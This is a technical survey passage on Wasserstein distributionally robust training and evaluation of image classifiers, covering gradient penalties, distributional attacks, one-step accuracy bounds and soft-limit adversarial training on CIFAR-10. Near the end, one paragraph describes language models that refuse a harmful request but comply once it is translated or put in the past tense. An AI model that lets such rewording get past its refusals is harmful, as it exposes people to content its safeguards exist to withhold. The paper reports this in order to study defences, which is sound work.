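Penalising input gradients is much older than Wasserstein DRO. Drucker and LeCun introduced double backpropagation in the early 1990s to help networks perform better on new data, and *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) revived their squared-gradient penalty as a defence against attacks. In the Wasserstein results, each version of this penalty corresponds to a different adversary. The mean gradient norm corresponds to a pointwise attack with a fixed radius, the root mean square gradient norm to an order-2 distributional attack with a fixed radius, and the mean squared gradient norm to an order-2 distributional attack with a fixed λ.

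Gao and colleagues were the first of these groups to make the connection for general smooth losses, and they later retitled their paper to call the penalty "variation regularization". The name marks a contrast with DRO based on reweighting. Earlier work by Lam, discussed by Bartl and colleagues, shows that the first-order term for a Kullback–Leibler ball depends on the variance of the loss across examples, whereas for a Wasserstein ball it depends on how fast the loss varies around each example. For example, if the loss is x² and half the data are at 1 and half at −1, every example has a loss of 1, so reweighting cannot raise the average. But Υ is 2, because moving the points outwards raises the average quickly.

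García Trillos and García Trillos derive the penalty using control theory. They treat a very deep residual network, in which each layer adds a small change to the previous one, as a system that evolves continuously from input to output. Training with the penalty becomes a control problem with a few times as many variables as ordinary training, regardless of the number of pixels. Double backpropagation is one of the algorithms that follow from their optimality conditions.

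Gradient penalties have had mixed experimental results. Finlay and Oberman wrote in 2019 that earlier versions had not been competitive with multi-step adversarial training, and reported that theirs was, in a fraction of the time. One reason for caution is that a small gradient at the training examples does not keep the loss low nearby. A ReLU network can be flat at an image and steep a short distance away, in which case neither the penalty nor a gradient-based attack detects the steep region. Finlay and Oberman list three conditions that together are enough for robustness: a wide margin between the loss and the level at which the classification changes, a small gradient, and a small error in the linear approximation. The penalty directly affects only the gradient. They also attacked their networks with methods that don't use gradients and concluded that the robustness was real.

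Those tests used penalties without a dataset-wide Υ, and Bai and colleagues published their two algorithms without testing either. In their 2025 follow-up, they kept the sensitivity formula for dividing the budget but trained against a 20-step attack, so the results provide little evidence about a single step.

Staib and Jegelka ran a closer test in 2017, before this theory existed in its present form. Their one-step method used the same Hölder argument to divide the movement within each batch. It was less robust on MNIST than multi-step pointwise training. The method amounts to training on moved data with Υ computed from the current batch, but they did not compare this value with one computed from the whole dataset.

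## How accurate the one-step approximation is, and what it guarantees

The expansion with δΥ is exact only in the limit of small δ, and the theory does not establish whether the radii used in attack benchmarks are small enough. Bai and colleagues tested this in 2023 on CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. They used 60 networks listed for attacks bounded in the maximum norm (the largest change to any colour value) and 20 listed for attacks bounded in the Euclidean norm. They measured how far a distributional attack could lower each network's accuracy and compared the results with a formula that needs only one gradient step.

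### A multi-step attack with a shared budget

The attack repeats the one-step distributional attack and rescales the result each time. For order 2, it works as follows:

1. Apply the one-step attack to every test image from its current position, with Υ recomputed from the current gradients and a small step length in place of δ.
2. Compute the root mean square distance of the images from their originals, and multiply every displacement by the factor that brings this distance to δ.
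3. Clip colour values to their permitted range, then repeat from step 1.

Computing the Wasserstein distance in step 2 exactly requires finding the matching between original and altered images that gives the smallest distance. This takes too much computation, so Bai and colleagues pair each image with its altered version. This pairing never underestimates the distance, so the attack stays within its budget. At p = ∞ with the maximum norm, the method reduces to PGD.

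The choice of loss matters much more in a distributional attack than in a pointwise one. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. As in the logistic regression example, its gradient tends to be largest on images that the network already gets wrong, so a distributional attack wastes much of its shared budget on them.

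AutoAttack also uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR). For a correctly classified image, DLR is minus the gap between the network's best and second-best class scores, divided by the gap between the best and third-best. For example, scores of 5, 3 and 1 give −2/4 = −0.5. DLR reaches zero at the decision boundary and can become large and positive once the image is misclassified. Bai and colleagues replace the positive values with zero and call the result rectified DLR (ReDLR). A misclassified image then has no gradient, so the attack stops moving it. If the rescaling later pulls the image back across the boundary, its gradient returns and the attack pushes it out again.

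The average accuracies were:

| Attack | Maximum norm, δ = 8/255 | Euclidean, δ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, AutoAttack | 57.66% | 75.78% |
| Distributional, cross-entropy | 61.32% | 74.62% |
| Distributional, DLR | 79.00% | 78.69% |
| Distributional, ReDLR | 45.46% | 61.69% |

The best distributional attack is at least as strong as any pointwise attack of the same radius, so the 61.32% accuracy with cross-entropy reflects a weak attack. A stronger distributional attack can lower accuracy by at least another 12 percentage points. Testing only with cross-entropy would therefore wrongly suggest that these networks resist distributional attacks better than pointwise ones.

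The extra loss of accuracy varies a lot between networks and sometimes reverses their ranking. In the per-network results of Bai and colleagues at 8/255, one network fell from 51.56% under AutoAttack to 29.66% under the distributional attack, while another fell only from 49.25% to 41.85%. The random-start FGSM network of Wong and colleagues fell from 43.21% to 36.96%, and the GradAlign network from 43.93% to 37.86%. Both were trained with a single-step attack, and both lost about half as much as the average. The distributional attack can flip some images that need a perturbation slightly larger than 8/255, which a pointwise attack at 8/255 cannot, so a network with many such images should lose more accuracy.

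The ReDLR attack is not optimal either. Bai and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes a mistake, on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images. The root mean square of these changes was 0.000711, less than a fifth of one colour level, so some distribution within that radius causes all 1,000 images to be misclassified. At the same radius, 50 steps of the distributional attack caused 934 to be misclassified. The accuracies in the table are therefore upper limits on the networks' accuracy against an optimal attack.

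A later attack, from Le, Dao and colleagues' *Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), was weaker than the 2023 attack on the networks that both groups tested at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. It leaves half of each image's mass in place and moves the other half by up to 2δ, which keeps the average movement within δ, as an order-1 ball requires. On a network with 67.31% accuracy under AutoAttack, it lowered accuracy only to 60.96%, compared with 52.03% for the 2023 attack, even though the order-1 ball contains the order-2 ball and so allows attacks at least as strong. On CIFAR-100, it left all three networks more accurate than AutoAttack did, because half the mass always keeps its original accuracy. The attack also gives every image the same limit of 2δ, so it loses most of the advantage of a shared budget.

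### Estimating robust accuracy from one gradient step

Running 50 attack steps on a whole test set took Bai and colleagues between 1 and 12 hours per run. Their faster method converts the expansion of the loss into a bound on accuracy. Let A be the accuracy on unaltered images, c the average loss on correctly classified images and m the average loss on misclassified ones. If flipping an image raises its loss from about c to about m, then every percentage point of lost accuracy raises the average loss by (m − c)/100. The adversary can raise the average loss by only about δΥ, which gives

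accuracy under attack ≥ A − δΥ/(m − c), approximately

Suppose A is 90%, c is 0.2, m is 2.2 and δΥ is 0.2. The adversary can lower accuracy by at most 0.2/(2.2 − 0.2) = 0.1, or 10 points, to 80%. Bai and colleagues also compute a version that replaces δΥ with the actual rise in loss after the one-step attack, and keep the lower of the two results. The network's accuracy on the images moved by that attack is an upper bound on its worst-case accuracy, because the adversary could use the same attack.

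The weak point in this argument is its assumption about how much the loss rises when an image's predicted class flips. An adversary can choose images near the decision boundary, where a flip barely changes the loss. With two classes, lowering the probability of the correct class from 51% to 49% flips the prediction but raises the cross-entropy by only 0.04.

The theorem behind the bound excludes this case by assumption. It requires a loss with bounded slope and a classifier that gets some images right and some wrong under every distribution in the ball. It also requires the correctly classified and misclassified parts of each such distribution to stay close to the corresponding parts of the original, within a distance that shrinks faster than δ. Bai and colleagues interpret this last condition to mean that the classes are well separated, so small attacks rarely succeed. Taken literally, the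 condition is too strong, because an adversary can shift all the correctly classified images by δ without flipping any of them.

However, some kind of separation is necessary. If images were spread evenly up to the boundary, an order-2 adversary could flip a share proportional to δ^(2/3) by moving only the nearest ones. For small δ, this share far exceeds a bound proportional to δ.

The limit is almost trivial for a fixed test set with no image exactly on the boundary. If the nearest image is a distance r from the boundary, the adversary can flip at most a share δ²/r² of the images, which is negligible compared with δΥ when δ is small enough. The theorem therefore gives little reason to trust the bound at a practical radius, and the case for using the bound depends on experiments.

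The method is much faster than AutoAttack. For a batch of 100 images and a WideResNet-28-10, a large image network, computing both bounds took 0.55 seconds, while AutoAttack took 401 seconds. At that rate, the full CIFAR-10 test set would take about one minute instead of 11 hours. Across six architectures, the speed-up over AutoAttack ranged from about 360 to 1,600 times. The speed-up over the group's own 50-step attacks was smaller, at about 50 times.

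The bounds were fairly tight for pointwise attacks at small radii. One network in the results of Bai and colleagues had 86.68% accuracy on unaltered images and 76.4% under attacks of size 4/255, where the bounds were 73.4% and 77.8%. The lower bound was much looser for distributional attacks. The same network had 83.7% accuracy under an order-2 attack with a radius of only 1/255, but its lower bound was 73.3%. Across networks at this radius, the gap between the measured accuracy and the lower bound ranged from 2% to 20% of the accuracy on unaltered images. Some of that gap may come from the attack, which can miss mistakes that a better attack would find. The results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet followed the same pattern.

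### Where the straight line fails

At 8/255, the lower bound exceeded the accuracy measured by AutoAttack for some networks, so the bound failed. Under pointwise attacks, the worst-case cross-entropy curves upwards as δ grows, so a straight line drawn from δ = 0 underestimates it. If the true rise in loss in the example above were 0.35 instead of 0.2, the formula would allow accuracy to drop by 17.5 points, to 72.5%. An attack that reduced accuracy to 75% would then violate the one-step bound of 80% but not the corrected one.

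With ReDLR and order-2 attacks, the curve bends the other way, so the straight line overestimates the worst-case loss and the bound is too low. This error is safe, but it makes the bound less useful and helps explain the wide gaps at 1/255.

Bai and colleagues propose replacing the linear approximation with the loss that a multi-step attack reaches. Five steps take about five times as long as one, and 50 steps about 50 times as long. They recommend comparing the one-step and five-step results. If the two are close, the linear approximation is probably good. If they differ, the recommendation is to use the five-step value and perhaps check it against ten steps. In their tests on order-2 attacks, with radii up to 1/255 in the maximum norm and 1/16 in Euclidean distance, the extra steps raised the lower bound and brought it closer to the measured accuracy. They did not report five-step or 50-step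 results at 8/255, where the one-step bound had failed.

Taking more attack steps also does not guarantee a valid lower bound on accuracy. An attack that stops at a local maximum below the global one underestimates the worst-case loss, so the computed "lower bound" is too high. If five and ten steps give similar results, the attack has converged, but possibly to such a local maximum.

### The kind of guarantee this is

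The one-step bound holds only up to a remainder that shrinks faster than δ as δ approaches zero, and nobody has computed the size of that remainder for these networks. For example, 0.1δ² and 1,000δ² both shrink faster than δ, but at δ = 1/2 they equal 0.025 and 250. The bounds are therefore estimates at any particular δ, rather than certificates. The June 2023 preprint by Bai and colleagues called them "certified", and the final version changed this to "asymptotically certified". Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory for the range of radii over which the bounds apply.

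A bound L on the second derivatives of the loss would remove this uncertainty, because the remainder for order 2 and Euclidean distance would then be at most Lδ²/2 at every δ. Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proves a version with Lδ² instead. At δ = 1/2, Lδ²/2 equals L/8, which is below 0.1 only if L is below 0.8. If L is known only through a loose bound of 10⁶, Lδ²/2 is guaranteed to stay below 0.1 only for radii under 0.00045, about a ninth of one colour level for the whole image. The certificate for the 2017 penalty method has the same limitation, because a provably safe λ also depends on L.

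Even with a known L, the result certifies only the loss, not the accuracy. One rigorous way to get an accuracy guarantee from it is to note that a misclassified image has a cross-entropy of at least ln 2, or 0.69, because the correct class has a probability of at most one half. The error rate is therefore at most the worst-case loss divided by 0.69. In the example, a worst-case loss of 0.6 guarantees an accuracy of only 13%, while the one-step formula gives 80%. Most of the difference comes from the assumption that the adversary needs m − c to flip an image.

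The order-1 bound, which adds δ times the steepest slope to the ordinary loss, does not depend on L but can be loose. Le and colleagues give an example in which the loss is |x| when x is between −1 and 1 and (|x| + 1)/2 elsewhere, and the only data point is at x = 2. The steepest slope is 1, so the bound allows the loss to rise by δ. But the slope is 1/2 at the data point and everywhere beyond it, and the true worst-case rise is δ/2. The first-order expansion also gives δ/2, although it would not account for the loss becoming steeper further out.

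For ReLU networks, Le and colleagues tighten the certificate by computing the slope in every region where the network is linear. They show that the upper bound can match the true worst case under certain conditions, and illustrate this on a network with two inputs and a hidden layer of eight units. They consider scanning every region impractical in general.

### What carries over to new images

The bounds so far apply only to a fixed set of images. Bai and colleagues extend them to new data with the triangle-inequality argument that Staib and Jegelka used, in which the radius grows by ε, the distance between the training set and the population.

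The difficulty is the size of ε. Let N be the number of training images and n the number of values in each. According to a result that Bai and colleagues take from Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, the expected distance is at most a constant times N^(−1/n). For CIFAR-10, N is 50,000 and n is 3,072, so

50,000^(−1/3,072) = exp(−10.82/3,072) ≈ 0.9965

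The bound for the training set is barely lower than the bound for a single image, which equals the same constant. Doubling the number of images would lower the bound by about 0.02%, and halving the bound would take 2^3,072 times as many images, a factor with 925 digits. A guarantee that adds an ε of this order to radii such as 8/255 or 1/2 has no practical value.

A better proof would not remove this slow rate, because *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (2017) establishes that the order-1 distance for a d-dimensional distribution shrinks at exactly the rate N^(−1/d). Photographs probably occupy a set of much lower dimension than their number of colour values, which would make the distance shrink faster, but not fast enough. If d were 30, N^(−1/d) would still be 0.70 for 50,000 images.

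The better reply is that the ball does not have to contain the population. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) points out that containing it is sufficient for the guarantee but not necessary. All that matters is whether the worst-case loss over the ball is at least as high as the population loss. Gao shows that a radius proportional to 1/√N can achieve this up to a small error. For order 2 and one network chosen without looking at the data, the result is that, with probability at least 1 − e^(−t),

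population loss ≤ average training loss + √(τt/N) · Υ + Lτt/N

Here Υ is the sensitivity on the population, and τ measures the population's spread. The factor 1/√N is 0.0045 for CIFAR-10, over 200 times smaller than 0.9965. A network with low sensitivity, meaning small input gradients, therefore also has a smaller gap between its training loss and its loss on new data.

The radius can still depend on the number of colour values, because τ can grow with it. Gao notes that, for order 1, any distribution on a bounded set meets the requirement with τ equal to twice the squared diameter of the set. For images with 3,072 values between 0 and 1, this gives τ = 6,144, and at 95% confidence the radius √(τt/N) is about 0.61. That is larger than the Euclidean radius of 1/2 in the attack tests. A smaller τ is plausible for real photographs, but justifying it would require knowledge of how they are distributed.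 For order 2, the condition on the population is stronger, and the formula again contains L.

Training chooses the network using the data, so a useful guarantee must hold for all candidate networks at once. Gao's simplest argument requires a radius of about √(d/N), where d is now the number of parameters. For a WideResNet-28-10, which has about 36 million parameters, this radius is about 27, ignoring constants. A finer argument removes the dependence on d in several examples, including linear prediction and kernel methods. Gao also applies it to gradient penalties for neural networks.

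Later work relaxes the conditions. Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023), in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, prove for general classes of models that the robust training objective bounds the population loss from above with high probability, without the extra error term. Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, extend such guarantees to deep networks with non-smooth units such as ReLUs. But these guarantees are for the exact worst-case loss over the ball. Both one-step estimates can fall below that loss, so if either is used in its place, the guarantee no longer holds unless the remainder is also bounded.

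## Training networks against distributional attacks

The two one-step training algorithms from 2023 remain untested. The distributional methods with the most complete results on image networks take ten or twenty attack steps per batch, and they use the Wasserstein theory mainly to decide how far the adversary may move each image. A 2022 method sets this distance by adjusting λ during training, and a 2025 method uses Υ to give each batch its own budget.

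### PGD, TRADES and MART as Wasserstein problems

TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, minimises the ordinary loss plus a weighted penalty on how much the network's prediction changes when the image does:

ℓ(θ; x, y) + β · max { KL(f(x′), f(x)) : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ }

Here f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two lists agree. The weight β sets the balance between accuracy and stability and is commonly set to 6 on CIFAR-10. A later method, MART, multiplies the penalty by one minus the probability of the correct class, so the penalty has more weight on images where that probability is low.

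The Wasserstein objective used so far cannot express TRADES, because its loss depends on the altered image but not on the original. *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2022) solves this by including each image twice, so a training example becomes (x, x, y). The adversary may change the first copy, but changing the second copy or the label has infinite transport cost. The loss can then compare the altered image with the original.

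The standard methods PGD training, TRADES and MART are special cases of the distributional problem, each with a different loss. In all three, the cost of moving an image equals the distance moved, up to δ, and is infinite beyond that. Every permitted movement then costs at most δ, so the average cost never exceeds the shared budget of δ. Each image can therefore move the full δ, as in a pointwise attack.

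### A soft limit in place of a hard one

The distributional versions replace the infinite cost with a steep one. For an image that moves a distance d, the cost is d if d is below δ, and otherwise

δ + (d − δ)/τ

A small τ makes the cost rise quickly beyond δ. Training on one batch then works as follows:

1. Start each image at a random point within δ of the original.
2. Move every input value by a small fixed step along the sign of the gradient.
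3. Pull the image back towards the original by an amount proportional to λ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, ten times in all on CIFAR-10.
5. Lower λ if the average cost of the movements is below δ, and raise it if the average is above δ.
6. Update the network on the altered and original images.

Step 5 updates λ by gradient descent on the duality formula, whose slope in λ is the budget minus the average transport cost. The attack has already determined how far each input moves, so this step avoids the separate search for λ that makes the exact problem slow. λ also carries over from batch to batch, which lets it reflect more of the dataset than the current batch, but it is always somewhat out of date.

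The pull in step 3 is simple arithmetic and needs no extra pass through the network. With a squared Euclidean cost, for example, the new position is a weighted average of the current and original positions. The method should therefore take about as long as PGD training with the same number of steps, although Bui and colleagues report no training times.

The resulting adversary is less distributional than the theory implies. Step 2 discards the size of the gradient, so an image whose loss rises steeply is perturbed as much as one whose loss is nearly flat. The soft limit also behaves much like a hard one at the settings that worked best. On CIFAR-10 these were δ = 8/255 and τ = 4/255, at which the formula penalises a movement of nine colour levels about nine times as heavily as one of eight. With τ = 1 the extra penalty disappears and the problem becomes ordinary Wasserstein DRO of order 1,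 but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 86.4% at the recommended setting to 68.7%.

Measurements of the attack are consistent with this. By the end of training, 78% of the pixels had moved further than δ, but none further than 1.1δ. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's observation that λ tends to fall to zero during training. With λ at zero, ten steps of 2/255 could move a pixel far beyond δ, so something was evidently still limiting the changes to the images on CIFAR-10.

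### Gains under pointwise attacks

The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at δ = 8/255. AWP also perturbs the network's weights during training. The ResNet-18 results come from 1,000 test images, and those for the larger WideResNet-34-10 come from all 10,000.

| Method | ResNet-18, standard | ResNet-18, soft limit | WideResNet, standard | WideResNet, soft limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
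| PGD | 42.5% | 44.8% | 52.12% | 52.98% |
| TRADES | 49.1% | 49.9% | 53.82% | 54.45% |
| MART | 48.2% | 49.1% | not reported | not reported |
| AWP | not reported | not reported | 53.91% | 54.40% |

The soft limit does better in every comparison, but most of the gains are below one percentage point, and a gain of 0.8 points on 1,000 images is a difference of eight images. More data has a much larger effect. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), by Gowal and colleagues, reports that extra unlabelled images raised the robust accuracy of TRADES from 51.91% to 59.45%.

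Against a 200-step PGD attack, PGD training with the soft limit reached 48.9% accuracy, compared with 46.0% for standard PGD training. Raising the standard attack radius by 10% to match the soft limit gave 46.7%, so a slightly larger radius does not explain the improvement.

On MNIST, with a nominal training radius of 0.3, the soft limit raised accuracy under PGD attacks of size 0.4 to 94.5%, from 0.6% with standard TRADES. Bui and colleagues used a different cost for MNIST, which pulls back only the most altered pixel at each step. The other pixels could move well beyond 0.3 over the 40 steps, so the network may simply have trained on larger attacks. The comparisons with a larger hard limit were all on CIFAR-10 and do not rule out this explanation.

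The paper also tests the fixed-λ method of Sinha and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. Lowering λ from 5 to 0.1 raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 13.7% to 45.2%, about the same as PGD training with the soft limit. But it also reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 90.9% to 71.6%, almost 15 points below the soft-limit network. These results suggest that training with the soft limit works better than training with a plain penalty. However, all the attacks in the paper were pointwise, so the results don't show whether any of the networks became more robust to distributional attacks.

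### A budget for each batch

In 2025, Bai and colleagues trained directly against the order-2 distributional attack and tested the networks with that attack too. Recomputing Υ on the whole training set after every update would take far too long, so they estimate it from a sample and use the estimate to work out how much of the budget each batch should get:

1. Draw a random 10% of the training set, compute the input gradients, and estimate Υ from them. Move the stored Υ towards this estimate, or replace it.
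2. Draw a batch of 512 images and compute Υ_B, the root mean square gradient norm within the batch.
3. Give the batch the budget δ_B = δΥ_B/Υ.
4. Run a 20-step distributional attack on the batch, keeping the root mean square movement within δ_B.
5. Update the network with a TRADES-style loss, using cross-entropy to measure the change in prediction.

In the earlier example, two images have gradient norms 1 and 3, and δ = 0.1. If each image forms its own batch, the budgets are 0.045 and 0.134, the same distances that the one-step attack on the whole dataset moves them. With equal budgets of 0.1, the attack would be pointwise. In general, if Υ is exact and the network does not change during an epoch, the mean of the squared batch budgets over that epoch is δ², so the combined attack stays inside the Wasserstein ball.

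Sampling 10% also largely removes the bias from computing Υ on one batch. In the earlier example, where batches of 128 underestimated Υ by 18%, estimates from 4,000 images would be only about 0.3% too low on average, although individual estimates would typically be off by about 8%.

The attack in step 4 uses the ReDLR loss so that it does not move images that are already misclassified. The update cannot use ReDLR, because the network would then learn nothing from those images. The TRADES penalty would be hard to use in the attack. It is zero at the original image and positive everywhere else, so its gradient at the original image is zero. Υ would then also be zero, and the formula for the batch budget would fail.

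Dividing the budget this way weakens the attack, but not by much. On the five networks that Bai and colleagues tested, accuracy under the batch-budget attack was 0.03 to 7.3 points higher than under the full distributional attack and 6.6 to 13.9 points lower than under a pointwise attack. The gap to the full attack was smallest for the two networks on which the 10% samples estimated Υ most accurately.

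### Twenty-nine passes per batch

Bai and colleagues set aside 10,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images for validation, so a 10% sample contains 4,000 images. The passes for one update are:

| Part of the update | Passes over a batch of 512 |
|---|---|
| Estimating Υ from 4,000 images | 7.8 |
| Distributional attack | 20 |
| Updating the network | 1 |
| Total | 28.8 |

The batch gradients in step 2 need not add a pass if the attack reuses them for its first step. Seven-step PGD training takes eight passes. The first-order expansion therefore sets the size of the attack, but training still takes a lot of computation. Twenty epochs on 40,000 images require about as much as 460 epochs of ERM on the full training set.

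Sampling a fixed percentage also scales badly. For a synthetic dataset of 20 million images, 10% is two million, so estimating Υ once would take about 3,900 passes with batches of 512. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their sampling would not be feasible for such datasets and suggest smaller samples. This seems promising, because the precision of the estimate depends mainly on the number of images sampled and how much their gradients vary, and hardly at all on the size of the dataset.

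Updating Υ less often would save more computation, but outdated values may make training less effective. For all five networks, the best run replaced Υ with the latest estimate instead of averaging it with earlier ones. According to the paper, replacing Υ always worked better, but in its detailed results for four of the networks, replacement gave higher distributional accuracy in only 11 of 16 comparisons at equal learning rates.

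### Fine-tuning five robust networks

Bai and colleagues used the method only to fine-tune five networks that already resisted pointwise attacks, training each for up to 20 more epochs with δ = 8/255 and β = 6. The original TRADES network and a 2024 network by Chen and Lee had been trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. The 2020 network by Gowal and colleagues had also been trained on external images, and the 2023 networks by Cui and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues on 20 million synthetic ones. The table shows accuracy before and after fine-tuning.

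| Network | Unaltered images | Pointwise attack | Distributional attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.92% → 83.71% | 57.05% → 59.99% | 42.99% → 50.53% |
| Chen and Lee | 86.54% → 85.44% | 60.14% → 62.12% | 43.76% → 53.42% |
| Gowal | 89.48% → 85.93% | 66.44% → 63.39% | 50.99% → 52.14% |
| Cui | 92.16% → 88.88% | 70.92% → 68.71% | 53.16% → 58.02% |
| Wang | 92.44% → 91.45% | 70.62% → 69.19% | 52.14% → 55.93% |

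Every network gained distributional accuracy, by 1.15 to 9.66 points, and lost accuracy on unaltered images. Pointwise accuracy rose for the two networks trained without extra data and fell by 1.43 to 3.05 points for the other three. Chen and Lee's network gained a lot for so little training. Under distributional attack, it matched the best of the original five, which had trained on 20 million more images.

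Which layers to train depended on the network. Bai and colleagues either reset the last layer and trained only that, or added a little noise to all the weights and trained the whole network. The best distributional accuracy from each approach was:

| Network | Before | Last layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 42.99% | 41.76% | 50.53% |
| Gowal | 50.99% | 50.76% | 52.14% |
| Cui | 53.16% | 58.02% | 55.48% |
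| Wang | 52.14% | 55.93% | 49.00% |

For Chen and Lee's network, the paper reports only the best result, which came from training the whole network.

A plausible explanation is that the networks by Cui and Wang had learned features from millions of images, and 40,000 images were too few to replace them. Changing every layer damaged those features, and at the higher of two learning rates it left Cui's network with less than 20% accuracy under distributional attack. Training only the last layer protects the features but saves little computation, because the attack and the estimate of Υ still need gradients with respect to the input, which require backpropagation through the whole network.

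### How much of the gain is real

The biggest gap in this evidence is that Bai and colleagues ran no control in which they fine-tuned the same networks on pointwise attacks for the same time. The TRADES network and Chen and Lee's network became two to three points more accurate under pointwise attack, which suggests that further training of some kind could still improve them. Such training may also explain part of their gain under distributional attack.

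For each of four networks, the paper gives results for eight combinations of layers, learning rate and update rule, and its summary uses the combination with the highest distributional accuracy on the test set. For Gowal's network, seven of the eight combinations lowered distributional accuracy, so I would not put much weight on the 1.15-point gain from the eighth.

The tests also did not use the strongest available attacks. The original TRADES network kept 57.05% accuracy under the 20-step pointwise attack, but Bui and colleagues list it at 53.08% under AutoAttack. This difference of about four points is larger than the gain of about three points under pointwise attack.

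The distributional test has a similar weakness, because it used the same kind of 20-step attack as the training. A network can learn to resist one attack without becoming robust to others, as the collapses in single-step training show. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) describe a stronger attack in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*. It moves each image towards its most likely wrong classes until the prediction flips, then uses bisection to find a flip closer to the original. It then allocates the shared budget to the images that need the smallest changes to flip, splitting an image's mass where necessary, as in the knapsack problem.

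This attack lowered the distributional accuracy of Cui's original network from 50.96% to 35.17%, and that of Wang's from 52.34% to 34.73%. These drops of 16 to 18 points are more than twice the gains from fine-tuning. Le and colleagues did not test the fine-tuned versions, which may well keep some of their advantage. However, the fine-tuned networks' accuracies of 58.02% and 55.93% probably far overestimate their worst-case accuracy.

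Even solving the training problem perfectly might not give the most robust classifier, because training minimises cross-entropy, while the tests measure the error rate. Suppose a ten-class network always gives the correct class a probability of 0.11 and every other class slightly less. It never makes a mistake, but its cross-entropy is 2.2. Another network always gives the correct class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51. It is always wrong, but its cross-entropy is only 0.71. Le and colleagues prove that worst-case loss and worst-case error are guaranteed to rank networks identically only if the loss is equal to the number of mistakes, apart from a scaling factor and a constant for each label. They also found two trained CIFAR-10 networks that the two measures rank in opposite orders.

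Bai and colleagues did not train any network from scratch. They suggested that an objective combining pointwise and distributional attacks might avoid the loss of pointwise accuracy, but left it for later work because of the computation involved.

### Evidence beyond CIFAR-10

The soft-limit method also raised accuracy on CIFAR-100. With a radius of δ = 0.01, less than a third of the usual 8/255, accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 1.1 to 3.7 points. At 8/255 and under a PGD attack, the gain was 3.7 points for PGD training but only 0.5 for TRADES and 0.3 for MART.

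Le and colleagues tested an ImageNet ResNet-18 trained to resist pointwise attacks of size 4/255. It classified 52.92% of unaltered images correctly, 25.26% under AutoAttack and 2.65% under their order-2 distributional attack. The distributional attack took ten minutes for 5,000 images on one graphics processor, so measuring distributional robustness at this scale takes little compute. But no published ImageNet network appears to have been trained against a Wasserstein distributional attack, and the image experiments of Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues in 2026 still use CIFAR-10.

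Work on language models often uses "distributional" in a sense other than the Wasserstein one. Text is discrete, so gradient attacks usually alter the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) trains on such attacks and gives more weight to the examples with the highest loss. The weights come from a ball based on an f-divergence, a family that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the examples do not share a budget for how far they can move.

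Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, address models that refuse a harmful request but comply when someone translates it or puts it in the past tense. The researchers generate a wider range of prompts with another language model and combine these with attacks on the embeddings. This covers more of the data distribution instead of searching a ball around the training set. *Promoting Ensemble Diversity with Interactive Bayesian Distributional Robustness for Fine-tuning Foundation Models* (2025) does build on Wasserstein theory, but it aims to diversify the members of an ensemble of large pretrained models.

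Single-step distributional training has the least evidence behind it. Staib and Jegelka's 2017 MNIST experiment seems to be the only direct test on images of a one-step attack with a shared budget. The 2025 method would be easy to adapt for another test. With one attack step instead of 20, an update would take about 10 passes, nearly eight of them to estimate Υ. Estimating Υ once per epoch, as in the 2023 algorithms, would reduce the total to three.

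## Smoothed and learned adversaries that cost more than adversarial training

The attacks described so far follow the loss gradient from each training image to one altered image, so they can miss other altered images with higher loss. Several methods use more computation in the search: some average over noisy copies of each image, some simulate random motion that can leave a local maximum, and others train a second network to produce the altered data. Most of these methods keep λ fixed, and only a few of the experiments involve a deep network.

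### Replacing the maximum with an average of exponentials

Wang, Gao and Xie (2021), in *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, replaced the Wasserstein distance with the Sinkhorn distance, which adds an entropy term with weight η to the transport cost. The term is infinite for a plan that moves an example to a single point, so the adversary has to spread each example out. For squared Euclidean distance, this amounts to an adversary that starts from random noise around every example and shifts probability towards the noisy copies with a high loss. The duality formula becomes

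worst-case loss = min over λ ≥ 0 of [ λr + (1/n) Σᵢ λη · log( average over z of exp( ℓ(θ; z, yᵢ)/(λη) ) ) ]

Here z follows a normal distribution centred on xᵢ, with variance η/2 for each input value. The number r replaces δ² and limits how far the adversary may depart from plain noise. At r = 0, training reduces to ERM on noisy images.

As η goes to zero, the noise narrows and the exponential gives more and more weight to the highest losses, so the logarithm for each example converges to the penalised maximum of Sinha and colleagues. In the x² example with λ = 3, the penalised maximum is 1.5x² and the smoothed version is 1.5x² + 0.61η, so they differ by 0.06 at η = 0.1. Smoothing changes the worst-case distribution more visibly. At the same η, the adversary spreads x around 1.5x with a standard deviation of 0.27 instead of moving it to exactly 1.5x.

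Smoothing removes the kinks in the training objective where two peaks are equally high, because the average of exponentials shifts its weight gradually from one peak to the other. It also removes the need to find the highest peak. The hard part is instead estimating the average, which a computer can only do by sampling.

### Why a few samples give a biased gradient

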